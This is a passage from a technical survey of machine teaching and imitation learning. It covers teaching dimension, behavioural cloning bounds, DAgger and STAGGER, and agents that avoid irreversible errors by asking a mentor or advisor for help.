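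A *teaching sequence* for a target h* is a list of labelled examples consistent with h* and no other hypothesis in H. The *teaching dimension* of H is the length of the shortest teaching sequence for the hardest target to teach. The sequence works for any learner that chooses a hypothesis consistent with its data, because only h* is left. This rules out secret codes, in which the teacher and learner agree beforehand that a certain input stands for a certain target.

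Suppose the target is the conjunction of variables 2, 5 and 9, out of ten. The teacher can identify it with four examples:

1. An input with ones only at 2, 5 and 9, labelled true. None of the other seven variables can be in the conjunction, which cuts the candidates from 1,024 to 8.
2. The same input with variable 2 changed to 0, labelled false. Variable 2 must be in the conjunction, which leaves 4 candidates.
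3. The first input with variable 5 changed to 0, labelled false, which leaves 2.
4. The first input with variable 9 changed to 0, labelled false, which leaves only the target.

Three examples would not be enough. The teacher needs one true input to rule out the conjunction of all ten variables, which leaves only two false inputs. For each false input, a learner could pick a relevant variable that is 0 in that input. The conjunction of the picked variables would fit all three examples but have at most two variables instead of three.

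In general, a monotone conjunction with r relevant variables out of n takes min(r + 1, n) examples. If the conjunction may contain negated variables, it takes min(r + 2, n + 1), because the teacher needs a second true input in which the irrelevant variables have the opposite values.

A teacher helps much more with some classes than with others. The four classes from the earlier comparison each contain 1,024 functions:

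| Class | Best KWIK bound | Best mistake bound | Teaching dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parities of 10 bits | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Monotone conjunctions of 10 variables | 1,023 | 10 | 10 |
| Thresholds on a scale with 1,023 positions | 1,023 | 10 | 2 |
| Functions true for one string of 10 bits | 1,023 | 1 | 1 |

A teacher can teach a threshold with two examples, the highest input that is false and the lowest that is true. Even the best teacher needs ten linearly independent inputs to teach a parity.

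Adding a single function to H can greatly increase the teaching dimension. If the last class in the table also includes the always-false function, a teacher must show that all 1,024 strings are false to teach that function. No finite class of the same size is harder to teach, because Goldman and Kearns prove that the teaching dimension is at most |H| − 1. Whenever it reaches that limit, removing one particular function reduces it to 1.

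Finding the shortest teaching sequence is NP-hard, so probably no fast method always finds it. Each example rules out some wrong hypotheses, and the teacher needs the smallest set that rules out all of them. A greedy teacher, who always picks the example that rules out the most remaining hypotheses, comes within a logarithmic factor of the shortest length. For some classes, even the shortest sequence is too long. Servedio (2001), in *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability*, showed that the teaching dimension is exponential for polynomial-size formulas built from "and" and "or".

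### A learner that knows it is being taught

A learner can infer more from an example if it knows a good teacher chose it. *Dynamic Teaching in Sequential Decision Making Environments*, by Walsh and Goschin, discusses a protocol in which the teacher and learner each assume the other acts optimally. One example is then enough for any monotone conjunction. When the learner sees the true input in which only variables 2, 5 and 9 are 1, it reasons that a good teacher would have set any irrelevant variable to 0, so all three must matter. But if a careless teacher leaves variable 7 at 1, the learner will wrongly include it in the rule.

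A teacher who knows a coin's true bias can help a student estimate it by choosing when to stop tossing, though not how the coin lands. Walsh and Goschin's teacher stops once the fraction of heads is within ε/2 of the true bias. They argue that the expected number of tosses is then proportional to 1/ε instead of 1/ε². In the worst case, the teacher still needs as many tosses as a learner working alone. Their proof uses a normal distribution and a continuous approximation, but a simulation with coins gave the same rate of growth.

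### Lessons the teacher has to act out

A teacher in an MDP has to travel to the right state while the learner watches every step, so it can't pick inputs freely. Walsh and Goschin therefore measure the expected length of the shortest route that shows everything the learner needs. Finding this route is also NP-hard. If a world has several cities with unknown rewards, the teacher must visit them all, so finding the shortest route means solving the travelling salesman problem.

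Doing a task as well as possible may be a poor way to teach how the world works. A strong billiards player leaves easy shots for the next turn, so a spectator rarely sees a difficult one. Walsh and Goschin give a more precise example with a row of bits. The goal is to turn every bit to 1. One action flips the first bit, and the other tries to move each bit along by one place but may fail at any position. An expert never turns a bit back to 0 once it is 1. If each move has a 50 percent chance of success, an episode gives only about two useful observations of the move at each position. A teacher can create more useful observations by putting alternating zeros and ones into the row.

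In Walsh and Goschin's practical method, the teacher first picks a small set of informative examples, then repeatedly goes to the nearest one it hasn't shown. They tested it in the simulated taxi world, where the learner had to find every action's preconditions. The lesson took 63 steps for a learner that made no assumptions about its teacher, and 45 for one that assumed the examples were well chosen. The teacher often drove to the corners, where it could rule out many irrelevant conditions at once.

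These lessons cover the whole model, but the learner may not need all of it. If the learner only needs to identify which of several slot machines pays best, and knows that exactly one is best, the teacher can play that machine once.

### Where to start a demonstration

In *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (2012), Cakmak and Lopes returned to inverse reinforcement learning, in which the learner infers the weights of the reward's features from the teacher's choices. Each demonstration rules out the weights that would have made another route better. Their algorithm greedily picks the starting point whose demonstration rules out the largest share of the remaining weights.

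The best starting points are those where two routes are almost equally good. Suppose a short road crosses difficult terrain and a long road avoids it. The learner can infer a lot about how much worse the terrain is than extra distance if the teacher starts where the long road is only slightly better, but almost nothing if one road is obviously better. In four small navigation tasks, getting similar results from random starting points took about 16 times as many demonstrations in two tasks and 8 times as many in the other two.

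Cakmak and Lopes then asked 80 people to pick the starting points. Of the 40 who got no advice, 5 chose an optimal set of demonstrations. The other 40 were told to look for places where several routes were reasonable, and 17 of them chose an optimal set. The advice reduced the average uncertainty about the rewards in all four tasks, but the difference was statistically significant in only one. In the task where dark terrain took ten times as much energy to cross as light terrain, 54 percent of the possible weights remained after unadvised teaching and 30 percent after advised teaching, while the best demonstration would have left less than 0.1 percent.

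### Teaching a policy directly

*Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (Bharti, Wright and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that only has to copy the teacher's choice of action. The learner scores each action with a weighted sum of known features and takes the action with the highest score. In the paper's example, a board has six slots, each of which is empty or holds one of four kinds of diamond. The player must take the diamond with the most edges, or the rightmost one if there is a tie. There are 5⁶ − 1 = 15,624 possible boards, but two demonstrations are enough to teach the rule.

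The learner's features are a slot's position and the number of edges on its diamond. The teacher can first show two diamonds with the same number of edges and take the one on the right, which proves that the weight on position is positive. The teacher can then put a diamond in slot 1 with one more edge than the diamond in slot 6, and take the one in slot 1. This proves that one extra edge outweighs five places, the largest possible difference in position. Every weight vector that fits both demonstrations picks the right diamond on every board.

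The teacher must know the learner's features, and some set of weights on those features must produce the target policy. With more than two features, finding the smallest set of demonstrations is again NP-hard. Bharti and colleagues' fast method finds a set at most about log(A − 1) times as large as the smallest, where A is the number of actions.

Some teachers can't demonstrate at all. A dog trainer, for instance, gives treats instead of fetching the ball in his own mouth. Zhang, Bharti and colleagues (2020), in *The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning*, analysed teachers who control the learner's rewards. A *Q-learning* agent keeps an estimated value for every state-action pair and usually takes the action with the highest value. The number of steps depends on what else the teacher controls:

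- If the teacher can choose the states and actions too, it needs one step per state, or S in total.
- If the agent chooses its own actions, the teacher may have to punish every wrong action in a state before the agent tries the right one. This takes S(A − 1) steps in the worst case.
- If the teacher must also respect which moves are possible in the world, it has to use rewards to lead the agent to each state. The number of steps is then of order SAH/(1 − q)ᴰ, where H is the length of an episode, q is the chance that the agent takes a random action and D is the distance to the most remote state.

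Random exploration makes the agent harder to teach, because one wrong step can ruin an episode. For a state ten steps away, the factor 1/(1 − q)ᴰ is about 2.9 if the agent acts randomly 10 percent of the time and 35 if it acts randomly 30 percent of the time. If the teacher can't influence the outcome of a chance event, each unlikely transition on the route further increases the number of steps.

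Zhang and colleagues conclude that learning from demonstrations takes the fewest steps, learning from a teacher's rewards takes more, and learning alone takes the most. This ranking assumes that the agent can reach every state without much difficulty. The teacher must teach the right action in every state, while the standard guarantee for learning alone requires only a nearly optimal policy. An agent learning alone can therefore ignore a state it almost never reaches, but a teacher who gives rewards may need exponentially many steps to lead the agent there.

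## How many questions must an imitator ask?

The apprentice learners that Walsh and colleagues study observe rewards, learn a model of the world and use it to plan. An imitator sees only its teacher's states and actions, and tries to act the same way. It has one function to learn, the teacher's policy, which maps states to actions. The KWIK definition leads directly to an imitator with a very strong guarantee.

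### Acting when it knows, asking when it doesn't

Suppose the teacher's policy is deterministic and belongs to a class that a learner can predict exactly from noise-free labels, replying "don't know" (⊥) at most B times. In each state, the agent consults this learner. If the learner predicts an action, the agent takes it. If the learner outputs ⊥, the agent asks the teacher what to do, takes that action and gives it to the learner as the label.

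This agent acts exactly as the teacher would. Both start in the same state and take the same first action, because the learner either predicts the teacher's action correctly or asks for it. Each possible next state is therefore as likely for the agent as for the teacher, and the same holds at every later step. On average, the agent earns what the teacher would earn under any reward function, although it never sees a reward. It asks at most B questions in total, regardless of how many tasks it performs or how long they are.

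For example, a driving instructor might set the steering angle by a linear rule with four unknown weights, for the car's position in its lane, its heading, its speed and the bend of the road. The agent asks only when its current four readings are not a linear combination of readings it has already asked about, which can happen at most four times. Otherwise it steers exactly as the instructor would, on any road. But if the instructor only chooses between left and right, according to whether the weighted sum is positive, no finite number of questions is enough, because these linear classifiers have infinite eluder dimension.

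An imitator could also guess, if the teacher watched every step and corrected each wrong action. With a mistake bound of M, it would act differently from the teacher in at most M episodes. If the teacher brakes above some unknown speed on a scale with 1,023 positions, an imitator that guesses will make mistakes in at most 10 episodes, while the KWIK imitator may have to ask 1,023 questions. Both need a teacher who stays available, whereas most research on imitation studies how well a learner can do after the teacher has left.

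### Errors that compound

*Behavioural cloning* requires no questions. The teacher records some demonstrations, an ordinary supervised learner finds a policy that predicts the recorded actions, and the agent then acts alone.

Suppose this policy picks the wrong action in a fraction ε of the states that the teacher visits. Over H steps, the chance of at least one error can be as high as εH. An error may take the agent to states that no recording contains, where it may fail for the rest of the episode. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the loss can therefore reach εH × H = εH². For ε = 0.001, the loss can be 10 out of a possible 100 when H = 100, and the entire reward when H = 1,000. Ross and Bagnell proved that the bound grows with the square of the task's length in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010).

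*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a learner predicts each symbol in a sequence from the one before. Given the correct previous symbol, the learner is wrong 1 percent of the time. When it uses its own previous prediction instead, one error makes the following symbols wrong too, until a second error cancels the first. Over 100 symbols, it then makes an average of 29 errors instead of 1.

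The loss also depends on the teacher. In *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, Syed and Schapire (2010) proved that the loss is at most proportional to the square root of the error rate ε in general, and to ε itself if the teacher is close to optimal. Under these bounds, cutting the loss to a tenth requires an error rate 100 times lower in general but only 10 times lower with a near-optimal teacher, who therefore needs to give far fewer demonstrations.

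### Counting spoiled episodes

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) avoid the quadratic growth by counting the episodes in which the learner departs from the teacher at least once, however many wrong actions follow. If that happens in a fraction p of episodes, and the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and R, the loss is at most pR. The fraction p is the same for the teacher's episodes and the learner's, because the two are identical up to the first disagreement.

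Suppose the teacher's policy is one of N deterministic candidates, and the learner picks a candidate that matches every action in n recorded episodes. A policy that departs from the teacher in more than a fraction p of episodes has a chance of at most (1 − p)ⁿ of matching all n recordings. The chance that any such policy does so is at most N(1 − p)ⁿ. Setting p = ln(N/δ)/n makes this less than δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner departs from the teacher in at most a fraction p of episodes. With 1,000 candidates, 1,000 recordings and δ = 0.05, p is about 1 percent, regardless of episode length.

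Foster and colleagues prove a bound of the same form,

8R ln(2N/δ)/n,

for cloning with the *logarithmic loss*. If a policy gave the recorded action probability q, this loss charges it ln(1/q), which is about 0.1 for q = 0.9 and 4.6 for q = 0.01. The older analysis counted wrong actions. The logarithmic loss also works when some candidate policies, or the teacher, act at random. If every candidate is deterministic, minimizing either loss comes to the same thing, as Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, point out. In that case, the improvement comes from the analysis and not from the loss.

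The bound is independent of H only if R and N are. If each step can earn up to 1, then R = H and the loss grows in proportion to H, still much better than H². If the policy also has a separate rule for each time step, ln N grows with H too, and the loss grows with H² again. If the teacher acts at random, the loss shrinks with 1/√n instead of 1/n, so halving it can take four times as many recordings. Foster and colleagues ran experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, rescaling the rewards so that the total didn't depend on H, and found that longer episodes did not increase the loss.

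They also proved that asking questions can't improve on this bound in general. For any n and H, there is a world with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every learner loses at least on the order of H/n after n episodes, even if the teacher names the right action in every state the learner visits.

A KWIK imitator would need only one question in that world, because the teacher's answer at the first state where the two policies disagree shows which policy is the teacher's. The learner in the theorem has a teacher only during its n episodes and may not reach such a state in that time, whereas the KWIK imitator can ask whenever it reaches one.

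### Labels on the learner's own route

Recordings show what the teacher does on a good route, but not how to get back to it. Ross and colleagues designed DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation) to collect the missing data:

1. The teacher gives some demonstrations, and the learner trains a policy on them.
2. The learner runs its policy. For each state it visits, the teacher names the action it would have taken there.
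3. The learner adds these answers to all its earlier data and trains a new policy.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, then keeps the policy that does best in validation.

The guarantee depends on u, the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. A policy that errs in a fraction ε of the states it visits loses at most uHε. With u = 3, H = 100 and ε = 0.001, that is 0.3, compared with 10 for the older cloning bound. DAgger finds a policy with nearly this guarantee after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uH, but here ε is the error rate of the best single policy on all the states collected. If one wrong action can ruin the whole episode, u is as large as H and the bound is again quadratic in H.

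The newer analysis of cloning removes much of this advantage. When one rule covers all time steps, Foster and colleagues' bound is of order uH ln N/n for DAgger after n fully labelled runs, and of order R ln N/n for cloning from n recordings. Since R is at most H, DAgger's bound is lower only if a wrong action does very little harm. But with a separate rule for each step, DAgger's bound becomes u ln N/n, which is lower than cloning's whenever u is less than R.

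DAgger also takes up a lot of the teacher's time. With 20 runs of 1,000 steps, the teacher has to give 20,000 answers, many of them about states the learner already handles correctly.

### Asking only when unsure

Chernova and Veloso (2014), in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, describe an agent that decides for itself when to ask (the method dates from 2009). The agent pauses for a demonstration in two situations:

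- **The state is unfamiliar.** The agent measures how far the state is from the nearest one the teacher has demonstrated. It asks if this is at least three times the average distance between a demonstrated state and its nearest neighbour.
- **The state is ambiguous.** The agent's classifier isn't confident enough about which action is right, perhaps because the teacher has done different things in similar states.

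Classifier confidence alone would not be enough. If the demonstrated states form a ring around an empty region, many classifiers are most confident in the middle, where there is no data.

Strehl and Littman's regression learner also tests separately for missing data and noise, but they proved that an input that passes both tests gets an accurate answer. The thresholds in confidence-based autonomy are rules of thumb, so the agent can be confident and wrong. The teacher therefore watches the agent and supplies the right action when it chooses a wrong one. In a simulated driving task, the agent needed fewer demonstrations when it, rather than a human teacher, chose when they were given.

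### Choosing which states to ask about

A learner that can choose the most informative questions needs fewer of them, as when it finds a threshold by repeated halving. An agent that asks only about its current state can't choose its questions this way. In *Active Imitation Learning via Reduction to I.I.D. Active Learning*, Judah, Fern and Dietterich (2012) wanted to reduce the number of questions similarly for an imitator that can try out policies in a simulator without the teacher.

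An imitator should ask about states that the teacher would visit. In other states, the teacher's answer may be useless. Once a bicycle is certain to fall, for example, no action can save it. But the learner doesn't know which states the teacher would visit unless it asks the teacher to act.

One of their methods solves this problem one time step at a time. The learner asks about some of the possible start states and trains a policy for step 1. It runs this policy in the simulator to see which states come up at step 2, asks about some of those, trains a policy for step 2, and so on.

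For some classes, a learner that chooses its questions needs only about ln(1/ε) labels to reach an error rate of ε, while one that doesn't needs about 1/ε. Keeping the total loss below 1 over H = 100 steps requires an error rate of about 1/H² = 0.0001 at each step. Ignoring constants, this takes 100 × 10,000 = 1,000,000 labels if the learner doesn't choose its questions and 100 × ln(10,000) ≈ 920 if it does. A second method, which learns one policy for all time steps, needs about 1,400.

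The figure of a million comes from the older analysis of cloning. If one rule covers all the steps, Foster and colleagues' bound implies that about 100 recordings are enough, again ignoring constants and the ln N factor. Those recordings contain 10,000 labels, so choosing questions still helps, but much less.

Judah and his co-authors also built a practical version. It trains five policies on different random samples of its data, runs all five in the simulator, and asks about a state that comes up often and on which the policies disagree. In a task where a cart has to balance a pole, this learner performed optimally after 30 to 35 questions. A learner that asked about each state on the teacher's route needed about 100 to get close to optimal. Learners that treated all states as equally relevant did badly because they asked about states where the pole had already fallen.

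Judah and colleagues tested confidence-based autonomy on the same task. It learned quickly at first but became confident too early, so it stopped asking and never reached the best performance. They tried several ways of adjusting the confidence threshold, but none worked on all four of their test problems. A KWIK bound rules out this failure within its assumptions, because the definition of KWIK excludes learners that stop asking before their answers are accurate.

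### A teacher who is sometimes wrong

The teacher's answers may also contain mistakes. In *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023) study a teacher whose answers vary randomly but who names the best action more often than any other. The learner aims to do as well as a teacher who always took the action this teacher is most likely to name.

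Recordings of such a teacher can be almost useless. Sekhari and colleagues construct a problem where the teacher's most likely action is always clearly the best one, but a learner with only recordings needs on the order of 2ᴴ of them, or about a million for H = 20. For example, a teacher who is right three times out of four gets through 20 steps without a mistake only 0.3 percent of the time, so the recordings rarely show the later part of the right route. An interactive learner can reach those states itself by taking the actions it has already learned.

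This result is compatible with the finding that cloning can handle random teachers, because Foster and colleagues only require the learner to match the teacher's performance, mistakes included.

The learner decides when to ask by estimating how likely the teacher is to name each action. With two actions, let f(x) be the probability that the teacher names the second action in state x, minus the probability that it names the first. The second action is best if f(x) is positive, and the first is best if f(x) is negative. The learner keeps all functions that stay close to its past estimates on the states it has asked about. It then finds Δ, the largest difference between its estimate of f(x) and the value any of these functions gives at x. If the estimate is further from zero than Δ, the learner acts without asking.

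Suppose the estimate is 0.5 and Δ is 0.3. The true value is then between 0.2 and 0.8, so the second action must be best. A KWIK learner that had to predict f(x) to within 0.1 would still have to ask, even though the answer couldn't change its choice. If the estimate were 0.2, the true value could be negative, and both learners would ask.

The bounds depend on the *margin*, the gap between the probabilities of the two likeliest actions. They are simplest for separate predictions, where the learner's choices don't affect later inputs. If the margin is always greater than ε, the bounds for a class of N functions are, without constants and logarithmic factors:

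- **Regret:** ln N/ε.
- **Questions:** d ln N/ε², where d is the eluder dimension.

For N = 1,000, d = 10 and ε = 0.2, this gives a regret of 35 and about 1,700 questions. Each input with a smaller margin can increase the regret by at most ε and the number of questions by at most one.

For an imitator, whose early choices affect all its later states, the limit on total regret over all episodes is of order H² ln N/ε², and the limit on questions is d times as large. With ten-step episodes and the same values as before, the limits are about 17,000 for regret and 170,000 for questions. A regret of 17,000 equals all the reward from 1,700 episodes, so the guarantee is informative only for an agent that performs the same task many thousands of times.

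The margin only needs to be large in states that the error-free teacher would visit. A human driver may be unsure what to do in a skid, but that doesn't weaken the bound if a driver who always took the best action wouldn't skid. The method also extends to several teachers with different strengths, such as one who drives well on motorways and another in cities.

A large eluder dimension raises the upper bound on the number of questions but not the upper bound on regret. Sekhari and colleagues show that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable. They give a class of √T functions for which any learner that asks fewer than √T questions in T rounds can have a regret of at least √T. Their general lower bound depends on the size of the largest star, where near matches can replace exact ones.

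### What a question costs

The theorem that interaction can't improve on cloning counts whole episodes, so an episode in which the teacher labels 100 states counts the same as one in which it labels a single state. Li and Zhang count labelled states instead. Their algorithm, STAGGER, runs the current policy for an episode, picks one state from it at random, gets the teacher's label for that state and updates the policy before the next episode. After n labels, its loss is at most of order uH ln N/n, the same as DAgger's bound after n episodes in which the teacher labels every state.

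The table compares the bounds for H = 100, rewards of up to 1 per step, u = 5 and N = 1,000, leaving out constants. In each case the teacher labels 10,000 states:

| Method | Bound on the loss | Loss with 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, older analysis | H² ln N/n for n recordings | 690, more than the maximum reward of 100 |
| Cloning, Foster and colleagues | H ln N/n for n recordings | 6.9 |
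| DAgger | uH ln N/n for n fully labelled runs | 35 |
| STAGGER | uH ln N/n for n runs with one label each | 0.35 |

A KWIK imitator with the same 1,000 candidates would ask at most 999 questions and lose nothing, provided the teacher stayed on call.

Asking a teacher a question usually takes more effort than recording one more step of a demonstration. If it takes C times as much, STAGGER has the better guarantee as long as C is well below R/u, which is 20 in this example. This advantage does not depend on the cloning bound being loose. In the two-state world of Foster and colleagues, cloning from n recordings loses at least on the order of H/n. STAGGER achieves that order with n labels, while the recordings contain nH labels.

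Li and Zhang assume that the learner can make as many runs of its own as it needs. In the example, STAGGER needs 10,000 runs, while cloning needs only 100 demonstrations by the teacher. That many runs may be acceptable in a simulator, but they could wear out or break a real robot.

The experiments compared STAGGER with cloning on four simulated robots that had to walk, run or hop, with another trained network as the teacher. When questions and recorded steps counted equally, STAGGER often needed far fewer labels, especially on the harder tasks. On several tasks, it matched or outperformed cloning with half as many. These tests don't check the theorem's bound, because the theorem covers a finite list of actions and the robots choose from a continuous range.

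### Recordings first, then questions

An imitator can also combine recordings with questions. Li and Zhang's hybrid method, WARM-STAGGER, first discards every candidate policy that disagrees with a recording, then runs STAGGER on the rest. They constructed a world where this works much better than using recordings or questions alone.

In this world, the teacher drives along the edge of a cliff and occasionally drifts onto a safe slope, from which it returns to the edge. A wrong action on the edge sends the agent over the cliff for good. A wrong action on the slope takes it to a rest area, where it stays until it learns how to leave. The two simpler methods fail for different reasons:

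- **Cloning** never learns how to leave the rest area, because the teacher never goes there.
- **STAGGER** starts with no knowledge and keeps falling off the cliff, so it sees only a few edge states at a time.

The hybrid learns the edge from recordings and then asks the teacher how to leave the rest area. Li and Zhang prove that the hybrid can match the teacher exactly with a constant number of questions and far fewer recordings than cloning needs.

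The simulated version had 200 edge states, 1,000 slope states and episodes of 100 steps. At equal total cost, the hybrid did much better than either method alone when it started with 800 recorded steps. With only 200 recorded steps, it still had to explore the edge before it could safely reach the slope.

A KWIK imitator that memorized the teacher's answers would ask at most 1,200 questions in this simulated world, one for each state on the edge and the slope. It would never go over the cliff or enter the rest area, but the teacher would have to stay available until the imitator had reached the last of those states.

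## Can asking for help prevent errors that cannot be undone?

The imitators described so far lose reward when they make mistakes, but most of them get another episode. A surgical robot or a spacecraft may not get a second chance. An agent that learns by trying every action will eventually try one that causes permanent damage.

### Traps

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a minimal example of an error that cannot be undone. An agent has two actions, a and b. Action a earns a reward of 1 on every step, while action b leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In a second world, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in has to try an action to find out, and if it picks the wrong one, it can never earn a reward again, so no algorithm can do well in both worlds.

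Optimistic exploration makes the problem worse. Suppose action a earns 0.9 per step instead of 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. Once an R-max agent has learned about action a, it values a at 9 but assigns the untried action b a value of 10, so it tries b and is trapped permanently. Kosoy notes that algorithms designed for low regret in sufficiently general classes of worlds eventually enter every trap they encounter.

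Most guarantees avoid the problem of irreversible errors through their assumptions. Some assume that the agent can recover from any state, or that the world restarts regularly. The PAC-MDP guarantee compares the agent only with the best policy from its current state, so an agent stuck in a trap counts as optimal again.

A KWIK imitator would handle both of Kosoy's worlds with one question, and it never enters a trap its teacher avoids. But for many classes of policies, it would have to ask its teacher far too often.

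### Ambiguous training data

In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) considered KWIK learning as a way to make highly capable AI systems safer. One of their eight research problems, *inductive ambiguity identification*, is how to build a system that detects when its training data don't settle how to treat a new case, and asks a person only then.

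Taylor and her co-authors illustrate this with a well-known parable. The US army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, and it does very well. Then the researchers discover that all the Soviet tanks were photographed on sunny days and all the American ones on cloudy days, so the network has only learned to measure brightness. Taylor and her co-authors wanted a learner that would notice it had never seen a Soviet tank on a cloudy day and would ask about one.

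They also wanted very strong guarantees, such as "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes." Conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible labels, can ensure that the set contains the right label about 95 percent of the time, but a single error might be unacceptable. Most methods that choose which labels to request assume either that the hypothesis class is very simple or that future inputs will resemble the training data. The second assumption fails if the Soviets start disguising their tanks once the classifier is in use.

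KWIK learning doesn't need inputs to come from a fixed distribution. If one hypothesis sorts pictures by type of tank and another by brightness, they disagree about an American tank in bright sunshine, so the learner outputs ⊥. Taylor and colleagues nevertheless thought the model insufficient for two reasons:

- Efficient KWIK algorithms existed only for simple classes, such as small finite sets and linear functions with few weights.
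- The guarantee requires a correct hypothesis in the class. Szita and Szepesvári's agnostic version relaxes this, but may need exponentially many labels even for linear functions.

They suggested looking for different statistical assumptions that would allow richer classes, such as neural networks. They also questioned whether a learner has to represent ambiguity as disagreement between hypotheses. It might instead keep a joint probability distribution over the answers to all possible questions, although computing with it exactly would be intractable.

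### Delegating when an action might be unsafe

Kosoy's agent can *delegate* a step to an advisor, which chooses and carries out an action while the agent watches. The advisor must be *sane*, meaning that it never takes an action that reduces the reward attainable in the long run, and in every state it takes a best action with probability greater than some ε.

A sane advisor does not have to be good at the task. If the world consists of ten slot machines and no traps, an advisor who picks machines at random is sane for any ε below 0.1. An agent that always delegated to this advisor would earn only the average payout, so to do better it has to learn which machines pay more.

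The world is an MDP with a finite number of states, and the agent knows the rewards. It starts with a list of N hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis specifies the transition probabilities and the advisor's policy. The agent works as follows:

1. It gives all N hypotheses the same probability, updates these probabilities after every observation, and drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η.
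2. At regular intervals, it draws one of the remaining hypotheses at random, according to their probabilities, and adopts the best policy for it.
3. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action in the current state according to every remaining hypothesis. If so, it acts. Otherwise, it delegates.

The check in step 3 relies on the advisor's sanity. An action the advisor might take under some hypothesis can't lead to a trap under that hypothesis. In the two-world example, the agent plans to take action a, but the advisor would never take a in the swapped world, so the agent delegates. When the advisor takes a, the agent can rule out the swapped world.

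The hypotheses only have to agree that an action is safe, even if they disagree about what it will do. The agent can therefore explore harmless uncertainties without asking for help, whereas a KWIK learner predicting transitions would output ⊥ for all of them.

Dropping unlikely hypotheses lets the learner ask fewer questions but carries a small risk of dropping the true one. Kosoy's bound on regret includes a term proportional to ηN to account for this risk. With 10 hypotheses and η = 0.001, ηN is 0.01.

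With a suitable η and interval length, the upper bound on average loss per step shrinks in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the upper bound on the number of delegations grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ)^(1/4). If 1 − γ is 10,000 times smaller, so that the agent looks 10,000 times further ahead, the bound on average loss falls to a tenth and the bound on delegations rises tenfold.

The worst-case limit on the average loss also grows with N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses, so 100 hypotheses contribute a factor of 1,000. Ignoring constants, the agent must then look more than a trillion steps ahead before the limit falls below 1, the largest possible loss. The theorem proves that an agent can learn to avoid traps with little help, but the limit is too large to be useful for a real machine.

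### Imitating without restarts

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) drops the restriction to finite MDPs. In their setting, what happens next may depend on everything that has happened so far, and the world never restarts. Their agent only has to imitate a demonstrator, so it needs no information about rewards.

The imitator assigns a probability to each of its models of the demonstrator and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. The leading models are those that remain probable enough compared with the rest. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any leading model gives that action. These minimums can add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to act.

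Suppose one leading model assigns probability 0.7 to braking and 0.3 to coasting, and another assigns 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator brakes with probability 0.6, coasts with probability 0.3 and asks for help with probability 0.1. It would never ask if the models agreed exactly, and it would always ask if one were certain of braking and the other of coasting.

If the 70–30 model is the true one, the car coasts with probability 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.33, including the steps on which the demonstrator takes over, compared with 0.3 if the demonstrator had driven throughout. In general, if the true model is among the leading ones and the imitator asks with probability q, each action is at most 1 + q times as likely as it would be under the demonstrator, so an action the demonstrator would never take has probability zero.

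Small increases can accumulate over a long run. The main theorem limits how likely an event can be under the imitator if it would be very unlikely under the demonstrator. The imitator also asks less often as it learns. Cohen and colleagues describe their results as the first finite error bounds for an agent acting in general environments. Earlier work had covered only what happens in the limit.

The imitator does not need a definition of danger, because the theorem applies to any event that the demonstrator is very unlikely to cause, including a disaster. However, the theorem assumes that the true demonstrator is among the imitator's models, and updating the probabilities of a rich set of models may be impossible in practice.

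### Multiplying the chances of safety

For that reason, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) avoid Bayesian inference in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. On each step, their agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what he would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, which they define as any irreparable harm. The agent tries to maximize the product of these probabilities over all T steps, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run.

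Small risks add up quickly under this objective. An agent that is 99.9 percent safe on each step has only a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 steps. To have a 99 percent chance of surviving that long, it has to be about 99.999 percent safe on each step.

Regret here is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's. Ordinary online learning only requires the average regret per step to approach zero, but this setting requires total regret to approach zero as the number of steps, T, grows. The number of questions divided by T must also approach zero. The agent never observes the probabilities of catastrophe, since in real life we see only whether a catastrophe happened. It learns only from the mentor's answers.

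To decide when to ask, the agent relies on an assumption called *local generalization*. Inputs are points in n-dimensional space. If the agent faces input x and copies what the mentor would do for another input x′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe on that step differs from the mentor's by at most

L‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs and L is a constant. In other words, what is safe in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one.

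This is not enough by itself. Suppose inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and divide that range into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, a separate coin toss decides which of two actions carries no risk. The other action's risk rises from zero at the edges of the section to 1 in 20,000 in the middle, so local generalization holds with L = 1.

An agent that asks 1,000 questions can learn the safe action in at most 1,000 sections. It has to guess in the rest, so it takes about 450,000 wrong actions over a million steps. Each carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but the agent's chance of surviving all of them is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor would certainly survive. Plaut and his co-authors prove that if the share of steps on which an algorithm asks a question approaches zero as T grows, its worst-case regret approaches 1.

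### Few mistakes, each with a small cost

In that construction, the mentor's policy can be any of 2^10,000 combinations. The positive result assumes the policy belongs to a known class that is learnable in the ordinary online sense. For example, the class may have a finite Littlestone dimension, in which case the result allows an adversary to choose the inputs.

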